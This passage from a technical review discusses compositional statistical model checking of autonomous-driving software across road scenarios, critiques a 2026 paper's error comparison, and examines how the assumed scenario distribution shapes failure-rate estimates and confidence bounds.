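ScenicProver divides the vehicle into parts, while Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026) divide the drive into scenarios in *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*. They simulate a straight road, an intersection, a roundabout and a curve separately, then estimate how often a car would satisfy a requirement on a route that joins them.

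Multiplying the pieces' success rates would give wrong answers. Suppose the rule allows at most one near-stop per drive. On the straight road, 80% of runs have no near-stop and 20% have one. At the intersection, 50% have none, 40% have one and 10% have more. Judged separately, all the straight-road runs and 90% of the intersection runs pass, so multiplication gives 90%. But a car that has already had its one near-stop must have none at the intersection, so the correct figure is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 82\%$. The method therefore records how much of the requirement's allowance each run has used, and carries the share of runs at each level forward to the next piece.

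Cars also leave the straight road at different speeds and positions from those at which the separate intersection runs started. Pomalapally and colleagues correct for this with importance weights, estimating both distributions from the recorded runs. The correction relies on two assumptions:

- The driving software reacts only to the current state. Software that remembers a pedestrian who has disappeared behind a van breaks this assumption unless the state includes its memory.
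- The states in which cars leave one piece overlap with the starting states of the next. No weight can make up for situations that the separate runs never covered.

Pomalapally and colleagues tested a neural network that drives in MetaDrive on seven routes with four requirements each, which gives 28 estimates. They used 1,000 runs per route for direct simulation and 1,000 per piece for the new method, and the two methods' estimates differed by 3.9 percentage points on average. The largest gap was 11.6 points (42.6% against 31.0%), on a route with pieces in random order, and they attribute it to poor overlap. The new method returns single estimates without confidence intervals, so a user cannot tell from the result whether an estimate is close to the one from direct simulation.

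They then gave each method 15 minutes per route or piece. On average, the new method produced 14.6 times as many runs as direct simulation, and they reported a mean error of 0.029 for the new method and 0.039 for direct simulation. However, they measured each method against its own earlier result, which hides any consistent bias. When both methods are compared with the 1,000-run direct simulations, the figures in their tables give a mean error of about 0.039 for each.

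Reusing the pieces is a clearer advantage. Simulating four pieces for 15 minutes each takes an hour of simulator time and covers all seven routes, while simulating the routes directly takes an hour and 45 minutes. The saving grows with every route that uses the same pieces. When the researchers gave both methods the same computing time for a single route, the errors were almost equal (0.038 and 0.039).

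### The distribution behind every figure

All of these estimates, like the percentages in the right-turn test, depend on a distribution that someone wrote. The share of scenes that ScenicProver can cover by proof has the same weakness, since it shrinks if the program makes rain more common.

Researchers can estimate the distribution of scenarios from recorded driving. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) uses the probability of an unsafe outcome under standard traffic conditions as its measure. Estimates from recordings are best for common behaviour, but failures tend to depend on behaviour that recordings seldom contain.

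Another reply is to publish results by condition and let others supply the probability of each condition. In the importance sampling example, 10% of runs failed in the 14 to 16 m bucket and about 1% elsewhere. If new traffic data showed that this bucket accounts for 40% of cases instead of 20%, the estimate would rise from 2.9% to 4.6% without any new simulations.

A tester can also compute a bound that holds whatever the probabilities of the buckets are. If each of the five buckets has 400 clean runs, the tester can divide the 5% risk of error equally among them. With 95% confidence, every bucket then has a failure rate of at most 1.1%, and so does any mixture of the buckets. This bound is almost eight times weaker than the 0.15% bound from the same 2,000 runs, which relied on the program's probabilities for the buckets. The new bound still assumes that the program's distribution is right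 within each bucket.

The choice of distribution matters less when a developer compares two versions of the same software on one program, because both run in the same situations. The ranking can still change with the distribution. For example, a version that is better in dry weather and worse in rain will rank higher on a program with little rain and lower on a wetter one.
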